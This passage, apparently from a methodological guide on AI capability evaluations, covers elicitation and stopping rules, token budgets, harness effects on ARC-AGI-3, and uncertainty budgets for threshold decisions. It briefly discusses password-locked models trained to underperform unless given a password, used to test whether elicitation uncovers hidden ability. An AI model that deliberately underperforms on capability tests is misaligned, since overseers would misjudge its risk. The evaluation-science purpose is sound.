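The Network wrote its guidance for automated tests in general and left agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, to other documents, though it considers many of its practices applicable to them too. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will next work on further practices, with a particular focus on agentic capabilities. The example test is agentic, so for now its authors would be using a split from guidance that wasn't written specifically for agentic tests.

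### Tuning, stopping and freezing

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute standardised elicitation across its teams. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It regards some elicitation practices as still evolving. A dossier can require the laboratory to record what it tried, though it can hardly prescribe how to write a good prompt.

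#### The log

The International Network asks evaluators to record each change, why they made it and what effect it had, including for settings they discarded. AISI's researchers also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Readers also need the dossier to include the failed settings so that they can see how many were tried. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 equally good prompts, and each measured score has an independent random error of 0.03. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be about 0.056 too high, and this advantage will disappear on fresh tasks. A large drop in score from the tuning tasks to the reporting tasks is therefore a warning, and METR lists it among the signs that the elicitation has been fitted too closely to one set of tasks.

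#### When to stop

METR bases its stopping rule on the reasons for failure. It calls a failure spurious if a small, general fix would remove it. Examples include a truncated prompt, a refusal or a model that waits for a human to confirm something. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall between the two, because a fix for one kind of task may cause trouble on another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid errors on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones.

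The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures, then works through the rest until it has addressed every major type. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, it may stop after addressing the five biggest causes. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into neat groups. Sorting failures also takes judgement, because a model that stops early may have been badly prompted or may be unable to find another approach. Two people could independently classify a sample of failed runs, and the dossier could report how often they agreed.

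Reading the failed runs is worthwhile even when the score seems clear. AISI found that Mythos Preview could not complete a cyber range focused on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT sections, so its failure was only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

#### Repairs after the freeze

Once tuning stops, the laboratory freezes the prompts, scaffold, budgets and grader, records the commit and starts the reporting run. The International Network doesn't want evaluators to look at the evaluation set during tuning, but METR lets them fix spurious failures that first appear in the final run, either by repeating the run or by counting it as a success.

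If the laboratory allows no repairs, a crashed server counts as a lack of ability. If it allows them freely, it can keep repeating failed runs until more of them succeed, since nobody looks for bugs in a success. This bias raises the score, which is cautious when the test is meant to rule a threshold out but a serious flaw when it is meant to show that a model has reached the threshold. A reasonable compromise is to list the permitted repairs before the freeze, limit them to faults in the software or infrastructure, and report the score with and without them. METR also checks for the opposite bias and treats a significant drop in the score from excluding or repeating runs as evidence of gaming.

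### How the token budget changes the score

The token budget has the best-documented effect of all the settings in the table. McFadyen and colleagues raised it far above common practice for six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five general benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
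|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M tokens | 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, scores rose by 1.3 points when the token budget grew by only about a third. The gain per doubling of the budget was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. A laboratory that reports only that "more tokens added one point" omits the size of the budget increase, which readers need to interpret the gain. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from 12 tasks and differed widely between models.

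To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the growth at the cap:

*g* = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

Under this convention, growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and is called weak when it is below 1. The example test's limit of 0.02 per doubling is much more lenient, since it corresponds to 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The stricter limit would require detecting a gain of 0.003 per doubling, or one or two successes in 500 runs. A laboratory with 500 runs could not distinguish that gain from chance, so it would need more runs to lower the limit.

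The evaluator can plot success rate against token budget from one long run per attempt, by recording when each success occurred and working out what a smaller budget would have produced. This assumes that the model doesn't pace itself according to its budget. If the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, the laboratory should test the smaller budgets separately.

#### Cyber tasks and longer work

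For cyber tasks, the gains from larger token budgets showed little sign of ending. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely, and that software engineering may behave differently. McFadyen and colleagues' results for SWE-Bench Pro support the second caution.

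Task length explains part of the pattern. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon, the length of cyber task at which it succeeded 80% of the time, rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. A laboratory could use this relationship to choose a starting token limit for each task, though tasks vary considerably around the trend.

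Newer models also tend to benefit more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than the later ones did. A budget that was ample when the laboratory validated its method on existing models may therefore be too small for a new model, so it has to repeat the budget check for every model it tests.

#### Choosing where to stop paying

Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes accumulate, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. AISI suggests setting the budget at the lowest point to avoid overspending.

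That is a sensible budget for estimating what a capability costs to use. It could end the test too soon if it is used as a stopping rule for ruling out a threshold, because success rates may keep rising after the cost per success starts to increase. An attacker who needs to break into one valuable target will pay more than the average. It is better to base the budget on what the relevant actor could spend, and AISI uses elicitation to model how actors differ in skill and computing resources. Token prices also fall over time, so many people may be able to afford a budget within a year of release that only a large company could afford at first.

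Evaluation runs often cost less than expected. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, the example test's 500 reporting runs would cost about $5,000, or up to about $40,000 with eight times the token budget. Tuning costs extra, and may cost more than the reporting run because the laboratory tries many settings.

### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

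The International Network says that outputs should always be graded the same way for every model, but that whether to generate them the same way depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Identical prompts and scaffolds make a comparison easier to interpret. But a prompt that suits one model may limit another, and the second model's score is then a poor measure of what it can do.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are an unusually clear example of how a score can depend on the scaffold, also called a harness. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal, and it scores models on how efficiently they act compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same unpublished games.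 The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI had examined the same features in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but Astra also scored higher with these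 features in ARC Prize's own runs.

The effect of other settings depended on the harness. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. More effort did not always raise the score in the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort. A laboratory that tuned only effort in that harness would have found a large improvement but still ended up 37 points below Astra's best score.

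Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. If a policy had set a threshold of 80% on these games, whether the model reached it would have depended on the harness. The higher score is the relevant one for a rule-out, because customers and attackers can use the developer's features too. The Standard harness is better suited to comparing developers, although it may penalise models trained to rely on memory it doesn't provide.

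Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers about how much a model has improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, while Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness. The improvement was still large, but readers could not work out its size from the two figures being compared.

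Model-specific elicitation has its own fairness problem, because a developer knows its model better than an outside laboratory does and can work on it for longer. One remedy is to give each model the same number of tuning experiments and the same token budget, and let the resulting prompts differ. The laboratory also needs to limit how much the scaffold contributes. It could allow general tools and reminders but exclude anything that contains the solution to a particular task. The dossier can then include a common configuration for comparing models and tracking trends, and an elicited configuration for judging a model against the threshold.

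### The elicitation shortfall in the example test

After the freeze, the example laboratory runs the same model on its 100 reporting tasks under both configurations. The model scores 0.33 with the default settings and 0.42 with the tuned settings. At an uncertainty of 0.06, the largest the criteria permit, only a score below 0.401 rules out that the model reaches the threshold. The default score would have cleared the model, but the tuned score leaves it uncertain whether the model reaches the threshold.

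Elicitation accounts for the difference of 0.09. The elicitation shortfall is the capability that elicitation did not reveal, and the laboratory has evidence of one. On the tuning tasks, the last doubling of the token budget still added 0.03, above the limit of 0.02. If each further doubling added the same amount, a tenfold budget would raise the score from 0.42 to about 0.52, above the threshold. If the gain halved with each doubling, the score would level off at 0.45.

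Because the shortage appears on the tuning tasks, the laboratory can find it before freezing the method and raise the budget until the criterion is met. If it cannot raise the budget that far, it may freeze the method and run the test anyway, but the score will then be a lower bound, and the method will not meet the requirement for ruling the threshold out. The laboratory could still use the method to rule the threshold in for a stronger model.

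Even if an evaluation meets the budget criterion, its scaffold and prompts remain untested. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold throughout. METR suggests having another team try to improve the score substantially, and later comparing the laboratory's projections with what people get the model to do. It also mentions testing the procedure on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Because they know what the unlocked model can do, they can measure how much of that ability the laboratory's elicitation recovers without the password. A good result would be encouraging, though an artificial lock may be easier to undo than whatever holds back an ordinary model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness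 of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and no single experiment is likely to settle it for a new model.

METR also wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The example laboratory should not sign that declaration until it has tried a larger token budget, because its score is 0.08 below the threshold and it already knows that more tokens would bring the score closer. A gain of 0.03 matters here, though it would hardly count as dramatic in most tests.

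## Measuring precision and calculating uncertainty

The fourth part of the dossier gives how closely the method's scores agree across repeated tests and how far a reported score may lie from the true value. The experiments behind both figures belong in part three, the validation plan.

Few AI evaluators measure precision or calculate uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)* (Perrier, 2025) finds that AI evaluation in general makes little use of metrology, the science of measurement.

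### Repeating the test under three conditions

Chemists distinguish three kinds of precision by what they allow to change between measurements. Repeatability is the agreement between results that one team gets in a short time with everything held constant. Intermediate precision is the agreement within one laboratory over weeks or months, while staff, instruments and materials change. Reproducibility is the agreement between different laboratories that follow the same procedure.

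| Kind of precision | Experiment for a capability evaluation | Figure to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | One team runs every task five times in one session with frozen settings | Standard error of the score from run noise; 0.016 in the example test |
| Intermediate precision | The same laboratory repeats the whole test weeks later, with another operator and newly built machines | Standard deviation between sessions, with run noise removed |
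| Reproducibility | Independent teams run the written method on the same stored model and the same tasks | Standard deviation between teams, with run noise removed; 0.03 in the example test |

Independent teams also work on different days and with different machines, so the figure for variation between teams already includes variation between sessions. The laboratory should record the session figure but not count it twice in the uncertainty.

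#### Repeatability

A laboratory could run the whole test several times and take the standard deviation of the scores. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, ran one agent three times under an identical configuration. The largest standard deviation was 0.065, for the pass rate on easy tasks. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate.

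The variation within tasks gives a much better estimate of run-to-run spread than the variation between a few whole-test scores. Five runs on each of 100 tasks provide 400 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the spread), while three whole-test scores provide two.

The five runs must be independent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. They warn that caching by the provider, or a change in the service during the test, would break this independence. The laboratory can reduce the risk by switching off caching where possible and shuffling the runs so that attempts at the same task are not consecutive.

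Lowering the temperature would also make runs agree, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each rate becomes either 0 or 1. Run noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating the questions can no longer reduce the uncertainty, and the laboratory has tested the model at a setting its users might not choose.

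#### Intermediate precision

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, compares two sessions in which the same baseline agent attempted 128 tasks four times each per session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Based on the variation within tasks, the expected standard deviation of this difference was 1.44 points. Run noise alone can therefore explain the difference, although one pair of sessions is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

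For the example test, run noise would give the difference between two sessions a standard deviation of 0.016 × √2, or about 0.022. A difference of more than about 0.043 would suggest another cause. The laboratory might have changed a software library, or the provider might have changed the model. Perrier points out that reliability normally means getting consistent values from something that has not changed, but an AI system can change in ways an observer cannot see directly. Running stored weights on the laboratory's own machines rules out a change to the model. If the laboratory can reach the model only through a provider's interface, the session figure reflects both the method and the service.

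#### Interlaboratory comparisons and joint testing

To measure reproducibility, the laboratory gives the written method to teams that had no part in developing it. Each team builds its own environment, runs the same model and submits its score before seeing anyone else's. The teams can use the tuning tasks, so the reporting tasks stay private.

Suppose the teams' scores in the example test have a standard deviation of 0.034. Some of that spread would appear even if all the teams worked identically, because each score contains run noise of 0.016. The laboratory subtracts the squares to find what remains:

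√(0.034² − 0.016²) = 0.030.

Since every team runs the same tasks, the choice of tasks does not contribute to this figure. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly uses a random-effects analysis of variance to separate variation within groups of repeated runs from variation between the groups. Before pooling tasks, it subtracts each task's mean so that differences in difficulty are not mistaken for differences between groups. The example laboratory could do the same calculation with teams as the groups.

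The number of teams matters more than the number of runs. With six teams, the 95% range around the observed 0.034 would be 0.021 to 0.083. Few organisations can run a frontier agent test, so many dossiers will have to rely on two or three teams and should state how little that establishes.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have held joint exercises in which institutes from several countries test the same models. These exercises can reveal instructions that teams interpret differently. But if participants settle those differences during the exercise, their final scores will vary less than the scores of teams that have only the written instructions. If every team submitted a first score before discussion began, an exercise could both identify ambiguous instructions and measure how much scores vary without discussion.

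### The variance of a mean success rate

None of these experiments shows how the score would change with different tasks. Similarly, a chemist who measures the nitrogen in one bottle of river water ten times learns how precise the instrument is, but has to sample other places to learn how much the nitrogen varies along the river.

Let *pᵢ* be the model's long-run success rate on task *i*. Across the population of possible tasks, these rates have mean *μ* and variance *σ*²_b, the between-task variance. A single run either succeeds or fails, so its variance on task *i* is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The mean of this variance over all possible tasks is the within-task variance, *σ*²_w.

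The laboratory observes the success rate over *K* runs of each task. Averaging *K* independent runs divides the within-task variance by *K* but leaves the difficulty of the task unchanged, so the observed rates have a variance of

*σ*²_b + *σ*²_w/*K*.

The score is the average over *n* tasks. If the laboratory draws the tasks independently, the variance of the score is that amount divided by *n*:

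Var(score) = *σ*²_b/*n* + *σ*²_w/(*nK*).

Miller derives this result for language models from the law of total variance. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

For results that are either success or failure, the two variances add up to *μ*(1 − *μ*). The example test has a mean of 0.42 and a between-task standard deviation of 0.35, so its within-task variance is

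0.42 × 0.58 − 0.35² = 0.2436 − 0.1225 = 0.1211.

Run noise alone gives a standard error of √(0.1211/500), or 0.016. With the choice of tasks included, the standard error is

√(0.1225/100 + 0.1211/500) = 0.038.

#### Estimating the components

The observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.383, which is higher than the between-task standard deviation of 0.35 because it includes run noise. Zhou and colleagues estimate the within-task variance by averaging *K*/(*K* − 1) × *p̂ᵢ*(1 − *p̂ᵢ*) over the tasks, where *p̂ᵢ* is the observed rate on task *i*. They then divide that estimate by *K* and subtract the result from the variance of the observed rates to estimate the between-task variance.

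A laboratory that wants only the total sampling error can skip this step and divide the standard deviation of its 100 task scores by √100, which again gives 0.038. A laboratory needs the separate components to plan further testing and to estimate how much the score would vary if it repeated the same tasks.

A common mistake is to treat all 500 runs as independent. That gives a standard error of √(0.2436/500), or 0.022, which is too small for a claim about new tasks and too large for a claim about these tasks. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the interval calculated this way for the typical model was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. With correct intervals, the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

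The same score can have very different uncertainties. A model that always solves 42 of the tasks and never solves the other 58 has no run noise and a sampling error of 0.049. If the model had a 42% chance of solving each task, the error would be 0.022. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, asks evaluators to report this pattern separately, because developers can address a fixed set of failures more easily than unpredictable ones.

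#### Tasks that share material

The formula also assumes tasks are independent. Research tasks often share a codebase or dataset, and a model that cannot install one library may fail every task that uses it. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary standard error.

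Suppose the example test drew its 100 tasks from 25 codebases, four from each, and the success rates of tasks from the same codebase had a correlation of 0.3. The task term would be 1.9 times as large, and the sampling error would rise from 0.038 to 0.051. Adding the team and grader figures would bring the combined uncertainty to 0.062, above the permitted 0.06. The calculations below assume that the tasks are unrelated, which a real dossier would have to show.

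### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

A score can estimate how well a model does on a particular set of tasks or how well it would do on similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. It reports tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

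The average score is about the same for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty interval differs. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the standard deviation of the question results divided by √*n* gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from sampling questions, and the benchmark's questions are fixed. As a result, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

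#### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each task together with the ability of the language model. A simple version for one language model is

log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) = *a* + *bᵢ*,

where *a* represents the language model's ability and *bᵢ* is how much easier task *i* is than a typical task. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. The analyst assumes that the values of *bᵢ* come from a normal distribution, estimates *a* and the spread of that distribution from all the runs, and then averages the predicted success rates over the distribution to get generalized accuracy.

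On the three benchmarks, this approach gave estimates similar to the plain averages, often with narrower intervals. It also showed that the difficulty question writers had assigned in GPQA-Diamond was only weakly related to the difficulty for language models, so the labels may be wrong or people and models may find different things hard. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. Compared with the logical arguments, their results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question but more from question to question.

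The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. The assumption that task difficulties are normally distributed is doubtful for tasks that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models had the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, and the fit of a related statistical model was sensitive at such extreme pass rates. Also, none of NIST's three benchmarks involves long work with tools. The example laboratory could fit a mixed model to look for faulty tasks and check its main result, but base the decision on the spread of the task scores, which requires fewer assumptions.

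### When the normal approximation fails

The limits so far assume that errors in the score follow a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem (CLT), this is roughly true when a score averages many independent tasks. Miller bases his error bars on this approximation, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised tests often have too few tasks for it to hold. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions.

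The approximation fails most obviously for success rates near 0 and 1. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and therefore an upper limit of zero, as though the model could never succeed. The Wilson score interval, which is also approximate, gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.12. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives 0.13. These cases matter for showing that a model is below a capability threshold, because a model well below it may fail every task.

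Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these alternatives for a single AI model with one result per question. For grouped results, they propose a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall mean. Five runs of one task have this structure, with the task as the group. Of the methods they tried on grouped data, only this one achieved the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured it because they had generated the data from the same Bayesian model, but they also report checks with mismatched assumptions.

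Arawjo's simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items also support the Wilson interval for a single success rate. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly every small test. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless recommend resampling whole problems, having checked by simulation how often their intervals contain the true value. Arawjo has not yet reported validating methods for tests with several runs per item, so published work does not establish which method to use for the example test. The laboratory can compare the methods for its own design by simulating thousands of tests with 100 tasks, five runs per task and a known success rate, and counting how often each method's upper limit falls below that rate.

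At a score of 0.42, the choice between the Wilson formula and the normal approximation makes little difference. The sampling error of 0.038 is what 166 independent runs would produce, and for that number of runs the Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 0.484, while the normal approximation gives 0.483. The choice makes more difference for sub-skills. If only 25 tasks tested the interpretation of results, with one result per task, and the model scored 0.08, the normal approximation would give a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.19, while the Wilson formula would give one from 0.02 to 0.25.

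### The uncertainty budget of the example test

An uncertainty budget lists every known source of random error and combines them into one figure. Metrologists follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GUM covers quantities but not unordered categories such as "success" and "failure", so a single graded run is outside its scope. The success rate over many runs is a quantity, so its combined uncertainty can be calculated in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of the squared independent standard uncertainties.

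| Source | Where the figure comes from | Standard uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run noise | Variation within tasks in this test | 0.016 | 9% |
| Choice of tasks | Variation between tasks in this test | 0.035 | 44% |
| Differences between teams | Interlaboratory comparison | 0.030 | 33% |
| Grader | Comparison with human marking | 0.020 | 14% |
| Combined | Square root of the summed squares | 0.053 | 100% |

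The grader needs its own line in the uncertainty budget because all the teams use the same grader. If it tends to reject a certain kind of correct answer, it does so for every team, so comparing their results cannot reveal the error.

The upper limit is 0.42 + 1.645 × 0.0526 = 0.507, which is above the threshold of 0.50, so the laboratory cannot rule out that the model reaches it. Leaving out some of the sources of uncertainty would have led to the opposite conclusion.

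| Error bar includes | Standard error | Upper limit | Below 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run noise | 0.016 | 0.446 | Yes |
| Run noise and choice of tasks | 0.038 | 0.483 | Yes |
| All four sources | 0.053 | 0.507 | No |

If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, a score of 0.42 with this uncertainty gives a probability of about 94% that the true rate is below 0.50. Metrologists call this a conformance probability. The decision rule, with its guard band, requires 95%. The result falls short by only about one percentage point, so the verdict depends on the estimates for the teams and the grader being about right.

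The team figure is the least certain. If only three teams took part, a standard adjustment for the few degrees of freedom would replace 1.645 with about 1.73 and raise the upper limit to 0.511. The combined uncertainty meets the acceptance criterion of 0.06 only while the difference between teams is below about 0.042, and even data from six teams could not rule out a larger difference. The team figure also comes from a validation experiment on an earlier model, and teams may differ more on a new model that depends more on its scaffold.

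Bilson and colleagues note that a threshold is another source of uncertainty when it is derived from data or expert judgement. Ordinary conformity assessment treats the threshold as exact. The example policy sets the threshold at 0.50 by decision, so the uncertainty budget has no line for it, but the budget should include one if the threshold is estimated from the scores of a few dozen experts.

#### Which accuracy the threshold refers to

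The dossier's claim is about software research, which includes tasks that nobody has written yet. The laboratory therefore has to use generalized accuracy, and it should say so in the statement of intended use. Different wording in the policy could change the verdict. If the policy defined the threshold as a 50% success rate on these 100 tasks, the choice of tasks would add no uncertainty. The combined uncertainty would be 0.039 and the upper limit 0.485, so the laboratory could rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

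#### More runs, more tasks or more teams

The budget also shows what would make the method more precise. The last column assumes that the score remains 0.42.

| Design | Sampling error | Combined uncertainty | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, five runs | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.507 |
| 100 tasks, ten runs | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.505 |
| 200 tasks, five runs | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.494 |
| 100 tasks, five runs by each of three teams, scores averaged | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.494 |

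Doubling the number of runs hardly helps, because run noise is already the smallest source of error. Even unlimited runs would reduce the sampling error only to 0.035. Zhou and colleagues found an even smaller benefit on their problems, where unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by at most 14% compared with a single run. They tested at a low temperature, and models either always solved or always failed most of the problems, so the limit will differ for other evaluations.

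They also derive the number of runs that gives the smallest sampling error for a fixed budget:

*K* = √((*σ*²_w/*σ*²_b) × (cost of a new task/cost of a run)).

The two variances in the example test are nearly equal, so five runs per task is the best choice if a new task costs about 25 times as much as a run. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that would be $250 to write and check a task. A laboratory doesn't need to know its costs exactly. If a research task cost $2,500 instead, the best number would be about 16 runs, but using five would make the interval only about 4% wider for the same money.

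Averaging the scores of three teams would lower the upper limit as much as doubling the number of tasks, without requiring new tasks. The laboratory would have to commit to either design before testing the model. If it saw an upper limit of 0.507 and then added tasks or teams until the limit fell below 0.50, the chance of wrongly clearing a model would exceed the agreed 5%.

### Whether the tasks are a sample of anything

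The largest entry in the uncertainty budget depends on Miller's assumption that the questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This assumption is easy to challenge, because people write the tasks they can think of, keep those that a program can grade and discard those that take too long. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, which contains the most recent public problems on one website. They call treating these problems as a random sample an idealisation, and also report results for the fixed set.

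The objection is correct, but dropping the task term would not answer it. A laboratory that drops the term and still makes a claim about software research assumes that a different set of 100 tasks would give the same score. This is a stronger assumption than that the tasks were randomly sampled, and the spread of the task scores is good reason to doubt it.

The laboratory can define the population of tasks more concretely by writing down how authors find and accept tasks, having them produce more than the test needs, and drawing the reporting tasks at random. The example test already assigns its tasks to the tuning and reporting sets at random. The reporting tasks are then a random sample of what the procedure produced, and the task term measures how much the score would vary among sets of tasks written under the same rules.

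A separate experiment can partly test whether those rules favour the wrong kind of task. A second group, working only from the definition of the construct, writes another 100 tasks, and the laboratory runs the same model on both sets. If the groups produce the same kind of task, the two scores should differ by less than about 0.11 in 95% of cases. A larger difference would show that the score depends on who wrote the tasks. A smaller difference would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the comparison could easily miss a difference of 0.05 and both groups may avoid tasks that are hard to grade. The 0.035 in the budget is therefore best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, with habits shared by both groups listed among the limitations.

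### The elicitation shortfall as a one-sided bias

The budget contains no line for the elicitation shortfall, although the last doubling of the token budget still added 0.03 on the tuning tasks.

Every line in the budget describes an error that could push the score up or down, whereas an elicitation shortfall can only make the score too low. If the laboratory entered the shortfall as a fifth source, with a value of 0.03, the combined uncertainty would grow to 0.061 and the upper limit to 0.520. The lower limit would also fall, which would wrongly imply that the missing tokens might have inflated the score. The new upper limit would still be too low. Even under the lower of the two projections from the tuning tasks, in which the score levels off at 0.45, the upper limit around that value would be 0.537.

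Metrologists normally correct a known bias and include the correction's uncertainty in the combined uncertainty. This requires a measurement of the bias, but the example laboratory has measured only the latest gain and does not know how much further the score would rise. It should therefore report the score and its interval, and state beside them that the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, giving the size of the last gain and the budget at which it occurred.

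Keeping random error separate from any shortfall caused by a limited token budget also prevents a misleading improvement, because adding tasks reduces only the random error. With 200 tasks, the upper limit would fall to 0.494 and the model would pass, even though a larger token budget might raise its success rate above 0.50.

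## Testing for bias, interference, range and robustness

Repeating a test shows how much its scores vary, but would not reveal that every score was 0.10 too high. The fifth part of the dossier covers errors that repetition cannot reveal. It also establishes how weak or strong a model can be before the method can no longer measure it, and how much small changes to the method affect the scores.

| Characteristic | Question | Experiment | Number to enter | Typical failure |
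|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Do scores differ systematically from an independent measure? | Comparison with people, known models, another test or real work | The difference and its standard uncertainty | Treating agreement between two similar tests as proof of accuracy |
| Grader error | How often does the grader mark outputs wrongly? | People mark a random sample of outputs | Sensitivity, specificity and the corrected score | Checking the grader only on an older model's outputs |
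| Interference | Does anything besides the capability move the score? | Rewritten tasks, closed loopholes, variants that refuse less, transcript review | The change in score from each cause | Reading only the runs that software flagged |
| Working range | Which levels of capability can the test measure? | Counting tasks by difficulty; testing weak and strong models | The lowest and highest usable results | Quoting a precise result beyond the hardest tasks |
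| Robustness | Do small changes to the method move the score? | Planned variation of several settings | The effect of each setting and its standard error | Changing one setting at a time and missing combined effects |

### Bias and reference values

Without certified reference materials, an AI evaluator has to look for bias by comparing scores with weaker references, such as human performance, models of roughly known ability, other tests and real work. These references support different conclusions, so the dossier should state which one was used beside each bias figure.

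#### People

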